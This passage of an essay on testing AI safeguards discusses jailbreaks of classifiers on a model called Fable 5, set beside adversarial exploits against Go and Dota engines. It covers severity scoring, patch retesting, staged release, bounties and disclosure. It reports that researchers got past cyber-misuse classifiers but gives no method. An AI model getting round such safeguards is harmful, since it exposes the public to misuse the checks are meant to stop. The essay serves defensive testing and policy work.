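Trajectory Labs' 74 hours were not many by that measure. Successful bounty hunters reported that attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers, which covered a different subject, took 27 to 100 hours each. If Fable 5.1 were only as hard to break as those classifiers, a team could easily work for 74 hours and find nothing.

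As with the ring exploit, the first attacker usually needs far more effort than the people who copy the attack. A draft scale from Anthropic for the severity of cyber jailbreaks counts the two kinds of effort separately. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to use, for someone who knows the method?
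- How easily could an attacker learn the method?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If we applied the same questions to Go, the ring exploit would have scored highly on the first question from the start, because it let an amateur beat a superhuman engine. Its score on the last question would have risen sharply when players posted diagrams, although KataGo hadn't changed.

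Anthropic gives the lowest score on the last question to a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted person keeps secret. That score may be too low, because someone else could find the technique independently. Experts had noticed that engines misjudged loops at least a year before Wang and colleagues exploited the problem.

### Retesting after each patch

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order. A new classifier blocked more than 99 percent of uses of the technique Amazon had reported, according to Anthropic, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

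The 99 percent figure measures resistance to one known technique. Wu's repairs also did well against a known technique, then failed against new kinds of ring. Fable 5's new classifier may well cover more variations than Wu's repairs did, but we would need results from new attacks to know.

Finding new attacks takes a lot of computing, though, and in Go it took far more than the repairs did. A company that frequently adjusts its classifiers can't run a full search every time. It could rerun old attacks and a set of harmless requests after each small change, and search for new attacks after it repairs something serious or changes a large part of the system.

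Harmless requests matter when testing a patch because the patch can look successful simply by blocking more. Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked defensive coding work and found that they did so significantly less than Fable 5's. It has also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a small group first and tries to learn from them before giving more people access. The experience with the one-on-one Dota bot supports involving more people at some point, since visitors to the tournament found exploits that the professionals had missed.

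In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much. It instead let a limited set of partners use the model for defensive cybersecurity, and planned to apply what it learned to later releases. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. A few partners got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

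A restricted release gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers have an equally capable model. It is less useful for finding jailbreaks if the partners only use the model for their own work. KataGo's users used it that way for three years, and none of them published an exploit. But a developer can ask its partners to attack the model. Amazon, whose researchers found the way past Fable 5's safeguards, is one of Anthropic's partners.

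Releasing a model in stages also works better when the developer can go back a stage. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 when the government's order arrived, but Wu couldn't recall a KataGo network after the ring attack. Developers also can't recall a language model that people have downloaded, so a developer that plans to publish one has a good reason to host it first.

### Bounties and protected disclosure

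A bounty is more useful if the developer can act on the reports. The prize challenge for AWAKE reportedly uncovered a serious fault, but the match rules kept the developer from fixing it.

Companies can offer bounties before a release as well as after. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it opened another programme, for reports of cyber jailbreaks.

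Someone who breaks an AI system's safeguards may also face legal trouble, unlike someone who beats a chess engine. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne is trying to get companies to offer similar protection, known as a safe harbour, to people who study flaws in AI systems. The protection would cover research into unintended behaviour as well as ordinary security holes.

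The details of each company's policy matter too, because a researcher who finds a flaw the policy doesn't cover may have good reason to keep quiet about it. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) examines such policies, including which flaws are eligible, what researchers may not do, and when they may publish.

Even a good report to one company may not be enough, because the same attack may work on other companies' models. If the first company doesn't share the report, users of the other models remain exposed.

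Some reports have legal deadlines. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. One team took less than four days to learn to beat OpenAI Five consistently, so attackers could make heavy use of a new method before a 15-day deadline. But both deadlines apply to incidents, so if a tester reports a jailbreak before anyone misuses it, the laws may not require the company to tell anyone.

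### Objections to public testing

Attackers can learn from public testing, just as club players learned the ring exploit from it. If Go engines had controlled access to something dangerous, publishing the games would have been reckless. But the attack also led Wu to fix a problem he already knew about.

AI companies can get much of this benefit by sharing attacks privately, as Gray Swan mostly does. Participants still learn from a contest, and some may keep their best methods to themselves, so the most dangerous subjects are better left to invited testers.

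Anthropic cites a long-held view in computer security that responsible disclosure of flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This view is most convincing when defenders can fix the flaw. Ring attacks on KataGo kept returning after repairs, and some jailbreaks may be just as persistent. Anthropic's draft scale allows reviewers to raise the severity of a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix. The case for delaying publication is also stronger for such a jailbreak.

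Another objection is that open contests reward failures that look impressive. People collect whatever earns points, as Father did with draws against Leela, and a researcher can get attention for a jailbreak that helps nobody. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that, in one dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said some of the outputs a researcher had shared didn't come from the model and the others contained only general information that was already public.

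Organisers can pay more for attacks that work on many tasks and check whether a weaker model would have given the same answer. But they shouldn't ignore every failure that seems harmless. Many Go players had dismissed the passing exploit, but Wang and colleagues patched it, searched again and found the ring exploit.

A short trial can also create false confidence, as the Arena would have done if OpenAI had closed it after six hours. A company eager to release a model will be tempted to treat a trial that finds no problems as proof of safety. It can guard against this by deciding beforehand how much expert time the trial needs, and by continuing to pay for new attacks after the release.

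Developers can also test their testers by giving them a system with a known fault, as Kaur recommends. In Go, they could give a new team the June 2022 KataGo network without mentioning rings. If the team found nothing in a month, its failure to beat a newer network in another month would be very weak evidence that the newer one was safe. A language model developer could do the same with an old model that has a jailbreak the developer never made public.
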